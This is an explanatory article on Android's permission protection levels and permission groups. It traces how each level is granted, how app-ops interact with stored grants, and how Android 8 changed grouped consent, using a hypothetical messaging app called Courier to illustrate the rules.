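# Android permission protection levels and permission groups as a classification of risk

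## Permissions, protection levels and groups on Android

Android is Google's operating system for phones, tablets, watches, televisions and cars. Users can install apps from Google's store, from other stores or directly from a developer, and nobody has to vet an app before it runs. Permissions limit what these apps can access. A permission is a named right to use one protected piece of data or function, such as the address book, the microphone or the network. Every permission has a protection level, which indicates its presumed risk and determines how an app can obtain it. Android also puts related riskier permissions into permission groups, so that the user answers one question for several of them.

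### The sandbox and the manifest

On a traditional desktop system, a program can do anything the user who started it can do. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ransomware, which can encrypt a victim's files without breaking the system's rules because the victim's account is allowed to rewrite them. Android treats each app as a separate party with no inherent right to access the rest of the phone.

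Android isolates each app in a sandbox. When an app is installed, Android gives it a user ID, a number that Linux, the system underneath Android, originally used to tell apart the people using one computer. The app runs in its own process under that ID, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) keeps processes from accessing each other's data. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* describes an app A that tries to read app B's data or dial the phone without permission, and fails because its user ID lacks the privileges. The sandbox works the same way whatever language the app is written in, and on a properly configured phone an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel to break out.

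Permissions let an app use things outside its sandbox, such as the network for a messaging app or the phone's location for a map. When a map app wants the phone's location, it asks Android's location service, which checks whether the user ID behind the request holds the location permission. The service makes this check because "no app code can be trusted", according to AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of a guide from Android's source code. Some tasks need no permission. Google's *Permissions on Android* lists taking photos and pausing media playback among them. For a photo, an app can have the phone's camera app take the picture and return it.

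Developers declare the permissions an app may want in its manifest, a file in the app that describes it to the system. Any app can declare any permission, but the declaration is only a request. The guide that AICP hosts includes the system's record for Google's camera app on one phone. The app declares permissions for the camera and the phone's precise location, but the record shows the camera permission as granted and the location permission as not granted. An app cannot ask the user for a dangerous permission that its manifest does not declare.

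### Four levels, and groups

By Google's definition, a protection level describes how risky a permission could be and which steps the system takes before granting it to an app. Whoever rates a permission's risk therefore also decides how hard it is for an app to get that permission. In Android's code, the protection level consists of a base type and optional flags, but four levels cover most of what ordinary app developers will encounter.

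A normal permission lets an app do something that Google considers to pose very little risk to privacy or to other apps, such as making the phone vibrate or changing the wallpaper. The system grants it at installation without asking the user.

Dangerous permissions give an app access to private data, or control over the phone that can harm its owner. They include access to contacts, location, text messages and the microphone. Since Android 6, the user has to grant these permissions while the app is running, so developers also call them runtime permissions.

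Android grants a signature permission only to an app signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defined the permission. The certificate identifies the developer who cryptographically signed the app's code. Android makes the decision without asking or notifying the user.

App-op permissions, which Android's settings list under "special app access", cover operations that Google regards as particularly powerful or sensitive, such as drawing over other apps or accessing all stored files. An app cannot request them through a prompt. Google's *Request special permissions* explains that the user has to turn on a switch in the system settings.

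Android groups permissions because users cannot manage every dangerous permission one by one. For example, Google says the permissions to send and to receive text messages might belong to one group, since both concern how the app uses SMS. When an app asks for permissions from the same group, the user sees them in one prompt, and the settings page shows the whole group as granted once the app holds any permission in it. Google can move a permission to another group without notice, and it tells developers never to rely on the grouping.

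### Installation, runtime and the target version

Up to Android 5, users had to accept every permission an app requested before installing it, or go without the app. From Android 6, released in 2015, an installed app was no longer guaranteed to have every permission it requested. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who work at Google, attribute the change to the realization that users were not equipped to make such a decision at installation. Normal and signature permissions are still granted at installation, but this matters little because users do not decide on them.

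An app now requests a dangerous permission in several steps. It first checks whether it already holds the permission. If not, it calls a system function, and the system, not the app, displays a dialog asking the user to allow or deny the request. The app then receives the answer and continues with or without the permission. After repeated refusals, the system denies further requests without showing the dialog. Since Android 10, users have also been able to allow location access only while they are using the app. Android 11 extended that option to the camera and microphone and added one-time permissions.

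This design depends heavily on timing. Google wants an app to ask for a permission when the user does something that obviously needs it. For example, someone who presses a button to find the nearest cash machine expects a question about location. The guide in Android's source code describes the dialogs as confirmations of something the user already wants, and says a denied prompt probably means the app asked for something unexpected. Users can reverse an earlier answer in the settings, though the guide says few do.

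The permission rules for an app also depend on its target version, the Android release that the developer declares the app was built for. Android numbers its releases by API level, so Android 6 is level 23 and Android 17 is level 37. Without a target version, every change to the permission rules would break apps written under the old ones. An app from before Android 6 has no code for handling a refused permission and would crash if it were refused one. If the user withdraws a permission from such an app, the protected function therefore fails without raising an error.

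The target version can also change how much access a declaration grants. Google notes in its list of permissions that an app built entirely for API level 15 or lower receives the right to read the call log along with contacts. An app that targets level 16 or higher must declare call log access separately. A developer could therefore target an old release to get its laxer rules. Google's store limits this by requiring new apps and updates to target a recent release, but the requirement does not apply to apps from elsewhere.

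### A messaging app on an Android 17 phone

Suppose a small company publishes a messaging app called Courier. It targets Android 17, is signed with the company's own certificate, and declares five permissions.

| Permission | What it allows | Level | Who grants it |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNET | Opening network connections | Normal | The system, at installation |
| READ_CONTACTS | Reading the address book | Dangerous | The user, in a prompt |
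| WRITE_CONTACTS | Adding, changing and deleting contacts | Dangerous | The system, if the user has already allowed READ_CONTACTS |
| SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW | Drawing over other apps | App-op | The user, on a settings page |
| INSTALL_PACKAGES | Installing other apps | Reserved for the system | Nobody |

When a woman installs Courier from an app store, it can use the network immediately without prompting her. She could have seen the permission, INTERNET, on the app's store page beforehand. Nearly every app receives it automatically, but Android keeps it as a formal permission partly so that anyone can list which apps on a phone can send data to the internet.

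She then presses a button labelled "Find friends". Courier requests READ_CONTACTS, and Android shows a dialog where she can allow or refuse access to her contacts. If she refuses, she can still type in a friend's number. If she agrees, Courier can read her whole address book, including the entries for her doctor and her landlord.

A week later she wants to save a new number from a chat, and Courier asks for WRITE_CONTACTS. No dialog appears, because Android automatically grants a request when the app already holds a permission in the same group. The web page *write contacts*, which describes how malicious apps abuse WRITE_CONTACTS, notes that the permissions to read and write contacts have shared a group since Android 6. She agreed to let Courier see her contacts, and it can now change them as well. Besides leaking her address book, a malicious app with both permissions could replace her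 bank's number with a fraudster's, so that she calls the fraudster believing she has reached her bank.

Google is now dividing access to contacts more finely. In March 2026, Walker's *Contact Picker* (2026) presented a tool in Android 17 for sharing selected contacts with an app, because READ_CONTACTS often gave apps more data than they needed, according to Walker. Google Play will reserve READ_CONTACTS for apps that cannot function without it, according to Malwarebytes' *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* (2026). Courier's developer would have to argue that a messaging app cannot function without the permission, which is harder because users could type numbers into a box instead.

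Schenck (2026) reports in *Android is locking down permissions to keep apps from messing with your contacts* that apps targeting Android 18 will be able to ask to add or edit only one contact at a time. Contact managers, which have good reason to change dozens of entries at once, will get a new permission called MANAGE_CONTACTS. Google's list gives it an app-op flag, not the dangerous level. Courier targets Android 17, so it can keep using WRITE_CONTACTS under the old rule until its developer raises the target version.

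SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW would let Courier show new messages in a floating bubble while its user is in another app, as Facebook did with its "chat heads". It could also let a dishonest app cover a banking screen with an imitation. When the user turns on bubbles, Courier can only explain the request and send her to the right settings page. When she returns, Courier checks whether she granted the permission there. Google says in its list that very few apps should use this permission, and the detour through the settings makes it harder to grant by reflex.

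Courier never receives INSTALL_PACKAGES. Google marks the permission as "Not for use by third-party applications", and the certificate of Courier's developer does not match the one that signs the system. The user sees no request or refusal and cannot grant the permission herself. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe Android's security as resting on the agreement of the user, the developer and the platform, any of which can veto an action, and in this case the platform does. On the phones described in Android's source guide, the system's own package installer holds the permission. Manufacturers can give other powerful permissions to apps that they install at the factory, but they have to put those apps on an allowlist. The Android Open Source Project warns that from Android 9 onward a device with an unlisted app of this kind will not start. If Courier's developer only wants to offer an update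 file, a separate permission, REQUEST_INSTALL_PACKAGES, lets the app ask for an installation but not carry one out unaided.

Courier's user answers only one prompt and flips one switch for the app's four permissions. But the prompt covers both reading and rewriting her address book, and once she agrees, INTERNET, which Android rates as low risk, lets Courier copy the address book to a server. Separate prompts for each operation or each contact would let her make these distinctions herself. They would also interrupt her more often, and Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that people who face a yes-or-no prompt for every action stop reading the prompts. How well can a few levels and groups sort operations by risk, and what do users lose when a designer makes the sorting coarser or finer?

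## What the documents and source code say each level means

Google's definition of a protection level covers both a presumed risk and a procedure for granting the permission, and the two parts need different kinds of evidence. Android's source code is public, so anyone can check whether the system prompts the user before it grants a permission. Readers can learn from the documents that Google thought it harmless for an app to change the wallpaper, and sometimes why, but checking whether Google was right would take evidence about what apps do with the permission and what harm follows.

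Android Developers' *permission element*, the reference page on how to define a permission, mentions risk only for normal and dangerous permissions. The entry for signature permissions describes which apps qualify. The entry for dangerous permissions is vague about how the system grants them. It says the system might ask the user for confirmation, or "some other approach might be taken". This wording fits both the list that users accepted at installation before Android 6 and the prompts they see now.

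### One number for each level

Android stores a protection level as a single number, which combines one base type with any number of flags. Android Developers' *PermissionInfo*, the reference for the code that describes permissions, includes these values:

| Value | Name | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | normal | Base type |
| 1 | dangerous | Base type |
| 2 | signature | Base type |
| 3 | signatureOrSystem | Base type, deprecated since Android 6 |
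| 4 | internal | Base type, new in Android 12 |
| 16 | privileged | Flag |
| 32 | development | Flag |
| 64 | appop | Flag |

Developers write a combination with a vertical bar, as in signature\|appop. Its value is 2 + 64 = 66, or 0100 0010 in binary. The last four binary digits hold the base type, here 0010, or 2, which is signature. Setting those four digits to zero leaves 0100 0000, or 64, which is the app-op flag. A level has only one base type, but it can have several flags because each flag has its own binary digit.

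A permission's level can combine several values. The e Foundation, which maintains its own version of Android, hosts a copy of the source code in which the permission to collect app usage statistics has the level `signature|privileged|development|appop`, or 2 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 114.

In the code, app-op is a flag, although Google refers to "the appop protection level" in its guide for app developers. This matters because a permission with the app-op flag also has a base type, and often other flags, which can give some apps another way to get it.

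Google's documents are also inconsistent about knownSigner, which grants a permission to an app if the app's certificate is on an approved list. *Permission element* lists knownSigner as a base type and omits internal. *PermissionInfo* describes internal as a base type, and the source code that the e Foundation hosts defines knownSigner as a flag. The code takes precedence over the documents because phones run it.

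### Normal permissions

Because the system grants normal permissions at installation, an installed app usually cannot get a new one until its next update. *Add new permission flags implementation*, by the Google engineer Zhang, adds a flag for this case so that the system can record which normal permissions it withheld at the last installation.

Every app that requests a normal permission receives it. Mayrhofer and colleagues call these permissions "audit-only" and explain that their main use is to make an app's behaviour auditable, for example by listing the apps that can use the internet. The guide for system developers that AICP hosts gives two reasons for not asking the user: the function is not sensitive, or "additional checks exist". In the second case, a normal permission may well cover a sensitive function, because the system relies on another safeguard to protect it.

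If a developer defines a permission without setting a level, the system defaults to normal and always grants the permission. A permission can therefore be normal without anyone having judged it to be low-risk.

Google has written code that grants some normal permissions only if the app declares a valid purpose. Android Open Source Project's *Introduce new manifest elements for purpose declaration* lets a permission's definition list valid purposes and lets an app declare which of them apply to it. Under Gangu's *Update policy to revoke permission when purpose validation fails*, the system withholds a normal permission that requires a purpose if the app declares no valid one. One valid purpose is enough, even if the app also declares an invalid one, and apps that target Android 16 or earlier are exempt. According to documentation in the e Foundation's copy of the code, the check works only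 for normal permissions that Android itself defines.

The system checks the declared purpose against a list but does not check what the app does afterwards, so a dishonest developer can declare an acceptable purpose. An auditor can still compare the declaration with the app's behaviour. Gangu put the check behind a feature switch, and when the switch is off, the system grants the permission as before. The code therefore does not show whether phones in use enforce the rule.

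### Dangerous permissions

According to the guide that AICP hosts, "Dangerous is a synonym for runtime permissions in the Android platform". A system developer who wants Android to ask the user about a new permission sets its level to dangerous. In practice, the label selects this procedure, though it sounds like a finding about risk.

The "dangerous" label is hard to test. If Google labels a permission dangerous because it wants a prompt for it, and the permission has a prompt because of that label, then the label adds no evidence about harm beyond the decision to prompt.

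According to the Android Open Source Project, Android prompts users for runtime permissions so that apps can't access private data without their consent, and so that users have more context for the decision. However, the guide for system developers advises them to generally avoid runtime permissions and design functions that expose no private data, because users often choose badly when an app asks at the wrong time or without enough context.

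After the user taps "allow", the system stores the grant, but it does not rely on that grant alone when the app later uses the permission. Android has a second layer of controls called app-ops, which it uses to control and track access, according to Android Developers' *AppOpsManager*. Every dangerous permission that Android itself defines has a matching app-op.

Suppose the messaging app Courier tries to read the address book. The system first checks for a stored grant of READ_CONTACTS and denies the request if there is none. It then checks the mode of the matching app-op. Courier gets the contacts if the mode is "allowed", and the request fails silently if it is "ignored". Both checks have to succeed, so for a dangerous permission the app-op can block access but cannot grant it.

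Apps from before Android 6 depend on this silent failure. In Zhang's code, such an app still counts as holding its dangerous permissions after the user withdraws them, and only the app-op blocks access. App-ops also control access to location. A map app's app-op is set to "allowed" while the app is on the screen and changes to "ignored" when the user switches to another app. The map app then stops receiving locations, just as it would if the phone could not find a satellite.

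Permissions at the dangerous level differ in how apps obtain them. Android grants some in advance, without asking the user, to parts of the system and to apps for basic functions, such as the browser and the text-message app. The user can usually withdraw these grants, but the system can fix a grant so that nobody can withdraw it. Other dangerous permissions are "hard restricted": the system or the app's installer has to put the app on an allowlist before anyone can grant them.

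### App-op permissions

The guide for system developers reserves app-op permissions for a very small number of apps. It describes the procedure for granting them as "intentionally very heavy weight", so that users have to understand what they are allowing. Its example is INTERACT_ACROSS_PROFILES, which lets an app work across profiles, such as personal and work, that Android normally keeps separate as a basic security measure.

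The system checks an app-op permission in a different order from a dangerous one. It looks at the app-op mode first, and consults the stored grant only if the mode is "default":

| App-op mode | Stored grant | Can the app use the permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Present or absent | Yes |
| Ignored | Present or absent | No |
| Default | Present | Yes |
| Default | Absent | No |

On the phone in the guide, for example, Android's package installer has a stored grant for the usage-statistics permission. When the app-op mode is "default", the installer can read the statistics. If someone changes the mode to "ignored", the installer loses access even though its stored grant remains.

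A screen-time app from a store, by contrast, has no stored grant, so it gets nothing while the mode is "default". Its developer sends the user to the settings page, and when the user turns on the switch, the mode becomes "allowed". The app can then read the statistics, although it still has no stored grant. A comment in the e Foundation's copy of the code confirms that the system denies an app-op permission if the app-op is denied, or if the app-op is at its default and the permission is denied.

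This arrangement lets Android give system apps access from the start while the user's switch still overrides it. It also makes a permission's state harder to read, because a list of stored grants does not show which apps can use the permission. AICP's *App-ops* finds it confusing that some app-ops do not start in the mode called "default".

The procedure also varies between app-op permissions. According to the guide, most of them have exceptions, and Google recently added one for the permission that lets a browser or file manager install other apps. Users previously had to leave the app and change a setting. As Siddiqui reports in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 fixes a long-standing APK sideloading pain point* (2026), a test version of Android 17 instead shows a dialog inside the app and lets users grant the permission only until the installation finishes. Users can still allow installations permanently.

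The new dialog takes less effort, but its one-time grant also allows less. A browser with permanent permission could start another installation months later, when its user has forgotten about the switch. Google has weakened the protection if it came only from the effort required, but the one-time grant may be safer than the old procedure if lasting access was the greater problem. Both procedures use the same flag, so the protection level does not indicate which one a user will face.

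### Signature and privileged permissions

The certificate check for a signature permission establishes only that the same party signed the requesting app and the app or system that defined the permission. The check includes no review of what the requesting app is designed to do.

The harm a signature permission guards against depends on who defines the permission. A company might define one so that its calendar app can fetch a colour scheme from its email app. No outside app can use the connection, and little would happen if one did. When Android defines the permission, the potential harm is usually greater. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe signature permissions as a guard for internal or highly privileged actions, and give configuring the phone's network interfaces as an example.

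Manufacturers sign their own versions of Android, so they can write new apps that use the system's signature permissions by signing them with the same certificate. Before Android 15, a manufacturer had little control over which of those permissions went to apps that it had signed but not built into the system. Such apps now also have to be on an allowlist, as the Android Open Source Project's *Signature permission allowlist* explains. If an app is not listed, an ordinary phone treats it as if its signature did not match. Test builds of the system can still grant the permission on the signature alone.

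Some signature permissions instead protect an app from other apps. An autofill app, for instance, runs a service that fills in forms, and its developer requires any program connecting to the service to hold a signature permission. Android holds this permission, though the autofill app itself does not, so other apps can't pose as the system and use the service directly.

The privileged flag lets Android grant a permission to factory-installed apps. Each app must be on the manufacturer's allowlist and in a special folder of the system image. The factory version must already have requested the permission, because Android never grants privileged permissions that a later update adds.

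The Android Open Source Project requires manufacturers to use the folder and the allowlist, but lets them decide which apps to list. The guide for system developers says a privileged app "can be really any app including 3rd party apps", and it discourages using the flag without further restrictions. Trusting a phone's manufacturer therefore includes trusting its choice of partners.

### Any one route is enough

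When a level has several parts, an app needs to satisfy only one of them. The permission BLUETOOTH_PRIVILEGED, for example, has the level signature\|privileged. Mayrhofer and colleagues explain that the privileged flag lets an app in the privileged folder obtain the permission without the system's signature.

For the usage-statistics permission, the set of apps that can get access is

signature ∪ privileged ∪ development ∪ app-op,

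where each word stands for the apps that qualify by that route and ∪ means that an app in any of the sets qualifies. Adding a route can enlarge the total but never shrink it. A long list of restrictive-looking words may therefore describe a permission that is easier to get than one marked signature alone.

The development flag lets anyone with the phone and a computer grant the flagged permission through a developer command. The guide for system developers strongly discourages the flag because it "removes all guarantees the permission might otherwise provide". The usage-statistics permission has this flag. The signature part of its level doesn't stop an attacker who can send commands to the phone or persuade its owner to send them, though either is much harder than publishing an app.

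By contrast, allowlists, purposes and hard restrictions narrow access by adding conditions that an app must meet even when it has a route to the permission. Android keeps these conditions outside the number that encodes the base type and flags, so finding out which apps can obtain a permission requires reading the relevant rules and lists as well as the number.

### The internal level

An app needs only one route to qualify for a permission, which created a problem for Google. Android 10 had introduced roles, which are named jobs on the phone, such as browser or text messaging app. An app in a role can receive the permissions that job requires. If Google defined a permission as signature and added a flag for roles, the app in the role would qualify, but so would every app with the system's signature, and no additional flag could exclude them.

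The solution was internal, a base type that admits no app by itself. Zhang explains in *Add internal as a new permission protection level* that the system controls internal permissions through their flags and no longer checks signatures, which makes role-only permissions possible. In the formula above, internal contributes an empty set, so combining it with the role flag admits only apps in the right role. The type appeared in the first preview of Android 12, according to Android Developers' *Class android.content.pm.PermissionInfo* (2021).

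Google also had to change its compatibility tests, which check that manufacturers' versions of Android behave as they should. One group checks that manufacturers have not altered the permissions Android defines. The Android Open Source Project change *Add internal protection and role protection level to TestProtectionFlagsActivity* fixed a test that would otherwise have classified internal permissions as normal.

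According to the commit, the mistake came from a "bit-wise and", an operation that keeps some binary digits of a number and sets the others to zero. The older base types run from 0 to 3 and fit into two digits. Internal is 4, or 100 in binary. A program that keeps only the last two digits gets 00, the value for normal. The test would therefore have treated an internal permission, which is for a few selected apps, as a normal one, which any app can have.

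The mistake was in a test, not in the code that grants permissions, so the commit is not evidence that any phone gave an internal permission to the wrong app. It does show a weakness in the numbering. Normal is zero, so a program that drops a value it does not recognize ends up with the most permissive level. The function in Zhang's change that turns a level into text is safer, because it prints four question marks for an unknown base type and a reader can see that something is missing.

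### Whether the levels form a scale of risk

Mayrhofer and colleagues arrange Android's permissions in five classes "in increasing order of severity". Special access and privileged permissions depend on flags, so the classes do not correspond to the base types. The paper describes Android 11, so it leaves out the internal level.

| Class | Reason for the class | What an app needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit-only (normal) | Little risk to privacy or security | A declaration in the manifest |
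| 2. Runtime (dangerous) | Commonly used sensitive data | The user's consent in a prompt |
| 3. Special access (app-op) | More exposure or higher risk than runtime permissions | The user's consent in the settings |
| 4. Privileged | Actions such as changing secure settings or carrier billing | Factory installation and an allowlist entry |
| 5. Signature | Internal or highly privileged actions | A matching signature |

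There is a good case for this order. An ordinary developer like Courier's can get a permission in the first class without asking the user, has to persuade the user for the next two, and has almost no chance of getting one in the last two if Android defined it. The reasons also become more serious further down the table. It would be odd for Google to let users decide who can read their messages, yet reserve a harmless function for the manufacturer.

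The table uses two different criteria. For the first three classes, Google considers what an app could do with the permission and chooses how much to involve the user. For privileged and signature permissions, the system considers where the app came from and who signed it. Those facts measure trust in the code rather than the harm the operation can cause, so a permission's class may not match its potential harm. The company's shared colour scheme would be in the most severe class, while recording a private conversation, which could make someone lose a job or a marriage, requires only a runtime permission.

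One argument for ordering the levels by risk is that Google restricts an operation to trusted code because it would be very harmful if misused, so the class reflects that potential harm. This argument works fairly well for many of the permissions that Android itself defines, such as the one for configuring network interfaces. It fails for signature permissions that app developers define for their own convenience, and it works poorly for those that protect an autofill service, which are meant to ensure that the caller is really the system.

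Android's levels can also place one permission in several classes, which a scale of harm should not do. The usage-statistics permission has signature, privileged and app-op parts, so it belongs to the third, fourth and fifth classes at once. Its potential for harm is the same whether a user grants it in the settings or a manufacturer grants it at the factory.

The numbers in the code do not rank the levels by strictness either. The old type signatureOrSystem had the value 3 and signature had 2, although signatureOrSystem admitted more apps.

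Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*, a guide for security testers, rates permissions at three different levels as high risk: ACCESS_WIFI_STATE (normal), RECORD_AUDIO (dangerous) and BLUETOOTH_PRIVILEGED (which it lists as signature). This is weak evidence, since the ratings are one company's judgement and a tester may care about different harms from Google. It does show that people who rate permissions by risk can order them differently from Android.

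The levels are best read as a ranking of how hard it is for an app from an unknown developer to get a permission. The steps from normal to dangerous to special access reflect Google's estimate of harm, while the later steps mostly reflect the app's identity. This distinction matters in practice because an attacker can take over a privileged app through a bug. The app keeps its signature, its place in the system folder and its entry on the allowlist, so it still passes the identity checks, and the attacker can use every permission it holds.

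## How grouped prompts work and what Android 8 changed

Android needs the user's consent before it grants an ordinary app a dangerous permission, and the permission's group determines whether an earlier answer counts as consent.

### Why Google groups permissions

Google's main reason for grouping is the sheer number of runtime permissions, and Android's code once contained the full list. During the development of Android 10, the Android engineer Moltmann, in *Remove grouping for platform permissions*, deleted the lines that assigned each permission to a group. Those lines put 37 permissions into 13 groups:

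| Group | Number of permissions | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 7 | Reading the phone's number and state, making and answering calls, adding voicemail, and similar functions |
| SMS | 6 | Sending, receiving and reading messages of several kinds |
| Images and video | 5 | Reading and changing pictures and videos, and reading the locations stored in them |
| Contacts | 3 | Reading and changing contacts, and listing the accounts on the phone |
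| Location | 3 | Precise location, approximate location, and location in the background |
| Call log | 3 | Reading and changing the log, and handling outgoing calls |
| Calendar | 2 | Reading and changing events |
| Storage | 2 | Reading and changing shared files |
| Audio files | 2 | Reading and changing music and recordings |
| Camera, microphone, body sensors, physical activity | 1 each | The function in the group's name |

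An app that requested all 37 permissions would need 13 prompts, one for each group, instead of 37. The reduction comes from nine of the groups, because the other four have only one permission each. Most of the nine also combine permissions to read data with permissions to change it. In the SMS group, Google's engineers had flagged the permission to send messages as "costsMoney", since a text can add to the user's phone bill. The permission to read messages has no such flag, but both were in the same group, so consent to one covered the other.

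Google also argues that groups are easier to understand. Android Developers' *Permissions and User Data*, a guide from the time of Android 6 and 7, describes grouping as "simpler and more informative for users", who can then make meaningful choices without dealing with technical requests. This argument has some merit. Apps needed a permission called READ_PHONE_STATE to get a phone's device number, its SIM card's serial number or its voicemail number. Few people could say what a "phone state" is, but a request for access to the phone is at least in ordinary language.

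The same guide includes an opposite complaint from a developer who used READ_PHONE_STATE only to pause a media player during calls and found that the permission "seems to scare a lot of people". A group's name has to cover its most intrusive function, so the name can make a modest request sound alarming. The surveys and experiments address whether users know what a group covers.

The remaining reason is that grouping reduces the number of dialogs, though only within a group. According to the guide that AICP hosts, an app that requests several permissions at once may trigger several dialogs in a row. For example, a video call needs the microphone and the camera, which are in different groups, so the user answers two dialogs.

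The guide describes these dialogs as "user-confirmations" rather than "user-choices". That description fits the first request in a group well, but not a later request in the same group, because the system grants the later one without asking the user to confirm anything.

### The procedure for granting a permission

Suppose an app that targets Android 8 or later requests a dangerous permission it has declared and does not yet hold. The system then proceeds roughly as follows:

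1. It looks up the permission's group.
2. If the user has permanently refused the group, or an administrator has fixed the answer, it applies that answer without a prompt.
3. If the app already holds any other permission in the group, it grants the request without a prompt.
4. If the app holds nothing in the group, it asks the user about the group.
5. If the user agrees, it grants the permissions that the app requested. It does not grant the group's other permissions.

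An administrator here is usually an employer that manages its employees' phones. It can also set a policy that makes the system grant or refuse every permission request automatically.

Any permission in the group is enough in step 3. An app might request permission to receive text messages while the user is waiting for a login code, when the request makes sense. It can later request permission to send messages without triggering a prompt, so the user can't judge that request in its own context. Google strongly emphasizes asking at the right time, but under this procedure only the first request in a group has to make sense to the user when it appears.

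An app can gain a permission in an allowed group even if it had not declared that permission when the user agreed. *Permissions and User Data* says that users whose apps update automatically "will not be asked for additional permissions" within a group they have already allowed. Suppose the first version of the messaging app Courier declares only READ_CONTACTS, and the user allows it. A year later, an update adds WRITE_CONTACTS to the manifest. Courier can now get that permission without a prompt, even though the user agreed when the app could only read her contacts.

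### What Android 8 changed

Before Android 8, the system did not wait for the later request. When the user allowed one permission, the app immediately received every other permission in the group that its manifest declared. In its notice of changes for Android 8, Android Developers explains the correction with two permissions that belonged to the storage group, READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE for reading shared files and WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE for changing them. An app declares both but at first requests only the permission to read:

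| What happens | App targets Android 7.1 or lower | App targets Android 8.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The app requests READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE and the user agrees | The app gets both permissions | The app gets only READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE |
| The app never requests WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | It holds the permission anyway | It does not hold the permission |
| The app later requests WRITE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | It already has the permission | The system grants it immediately, without a prompt |

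Granting became separate for each permission, while consent stayed with the group. The user sees the same single question in both columns.

The difference is easy to write down. Let D be the permissions an app has declared, R the ones in its current request, and G the group. When the user agrees, the app receives

- D ∩ G under the old rule, meaning everything it declared in the group, and
- R ∩ G under the new rule, meaning everything it requested in the group.

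An app can only request what it has declared, so R is always a part of D. If the app requests everything it has declared, R equals D and the two rules give the same result. Even if it starts with a single permission, it can request the rest later and end up with the same access as before. (The formal comparison of coarse and fine schemes puts numbers on this.)

The change therefore does little against a dishonest developer, who needs only one more line of code, but it is more useful against mistakes. Suppose an honest photo viewer only requests permission to read files, and a bug makes it try to overwrite one. Under the old rule the attempt could succeed, because the viewer had received write permission without requesting it, whereas the new rule makes the system refuse. The list of granted permissions is also more informative, because the app has now requested each permission on it.

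The developers of Google's Chrome browser had to adapt to the new rule. In February 2017, about six months before Android 8 came out, Ted C, in *[Android] Explicitly request all needed runtime permissions*, wrote that Chrome had been requesting one permission in a group to get access to the whole group. It did this for location and files. For location, it requested precise location and received approximate location too. Under the new rule, any function that needed the approximate location permission would have crashed.

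Chrome's new code requested both location permissions when a website needed the user's location, so the browser's location access stayed the same as before. It requested only the read permission to open a file stored on the phone. The Android 8 rule thus made Chrome's developers decide which permissions each feature needed, and sometimes a feature needed fewer than the group had supplied.

It also meant more work. A reviewer noticed that part of the new code requested several permissions but checked only the first result, so Ted C changed it to check that the system had granted all of them. Ted C described the new best practice as requesting all the permissions and letting the system handle the granting. A developer who follows this advice loosely and requests every permission in a group at the first opportunity undoes Android 8's correction.

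The settings page also shows only the group, so a user who looks up the photo viewer there can't tell whether the app can change files or only read them.

### A correction that Google first wrote in 2015

In the Android 8 notice, Google says that earlier versions "incorrectly" granted the rest of the group. Yet *Permissions and User Data* had told developers that a successful request "grants access to all permissions in group", at least for users with automatic updates, and had presented this as an advantage for users. Either Google changed its mind and later called the old design a mistake, or the old behaviour was a mistake that Google had documented as intended.

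The code history suggests that granting whole groups was a mistake. In *Grant only requested permissions not the whole group*, the Android engineer Ganov described the policy as granting only the permissions an app requests. Ganov called the granting of whole groups a "regression", meaning that something that used to work had stopped working. Under the policy Ganov described, later requests in the same group would succeed automatically, which is the rule Google announced with Android 8.

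Before Ganov's change, when the user tapped "allow", the program granted every permission in the group. Ganov fixed this by giving it a list of the permissions in the app's request and making it skip the others. The program also granted later requests without a dialog if the app already held a permission in the group but none of the ones it was now requesting.

On 21 August 2015, the Google engineer Pedowitz removed the correction in *Revert "Grant only requested permissions not the whole group"* (2015). Ganov must therefore have written the correction by that date, while Google was finishing Android 6 for release in October. Android 6 and 7 were released with whole-group granting. Writing as an app developer, Ted C confirms that permissions since Android 6 had been "enabled at the group level". This history is consistent with the Android 8 notice. Google had identified the fault before it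 released Android 6 but did not correct it permanently until two years later.

Pedowitz listed two bug numbers but did not explain the removal, so the reason for it is uncertain. Google may have found that apps already depended on getting whole groups, as Chrome did. But Ganov's commit had also changed how phones behave when an employer's policy refuses all requests, making the code act when an app held the permissions instead of when it did not. A bug in that change alone could have led Google to withdraw the whole commit a few weeks before a release. The removal is therefore weak evidence that anyone at Google preferred granting whole groups.

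Google applied the new rule only to apps that target Android 8 or later. An app like the old Chrome, which requested one permission and used several, kept working until its developer raised the target version. But apps with older targets also continued to receive permissions they had not requested, even on new phones.

In Ganov's version, users still consented to whole groups on the settings page, because the filter applied to answers in a prompt but not to the switches there. Turning on a group gave the app every permission in it, including ones the app had never requested.

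If an app requested two permissions in a group together and already held one of them, the condition for silent grants failed. The program then put the group on its list for a dialog, even though requesting the same permissions one after the other would have needed no dialog. Years later, *Add test for partially granted group request* (Myren, 2020) added an automatic test for requests that expand a partly granted group.

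### When a permission changes groups

Automatic grants create a problem if a permission can move from one group to another. Android lets any app define its own permissions and assign them to groups. Suppose a developer publishes an app that defines a permission for controlling a decorative light and puts it in a harmless group. The user grants the permission, and the developer then releases an update that moves it into the SMS group. If the app then requests permission to read text messages, Android grants it without asking the user, because the app already holds a permission in that group.

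Moltmann's *DO NOT MERGE (O) Revoke permision when group changed* closed this route in Android 8. When an update replaces an app that defines permissions, the system compares the old and new definitions. If a dangerous permission has changed groups, the system revokes it from every app that holds it, for every user of the phone. An app that still needs the permission has to request it again, and the user gets a prompt unless the app already holds another permission in the new group.

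The check also applies when a permission that had no group joins one. It doesn't apply when a permission leaves its group without joining another, because a permission with no group can't lead to others being granted.

Google also added the same code to older versions. The e Foundation's *[automerger] DO NOT MERGE (M) Revoke permision when group changed* contains the fix for Android 6, the first version with runtime prompts. A later copy of the code that the e Foundation hosts still has the check, along with another for permissions whose definitions have changed in other ways.

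When an honest developer reorganizes an app's permissions for good reasons, revocation removes access the app had properly obtained, and some features stop working until users answer the prompt again. Google accepted this inconvenience because otherwise an old approval would count for a request the user had never seen.

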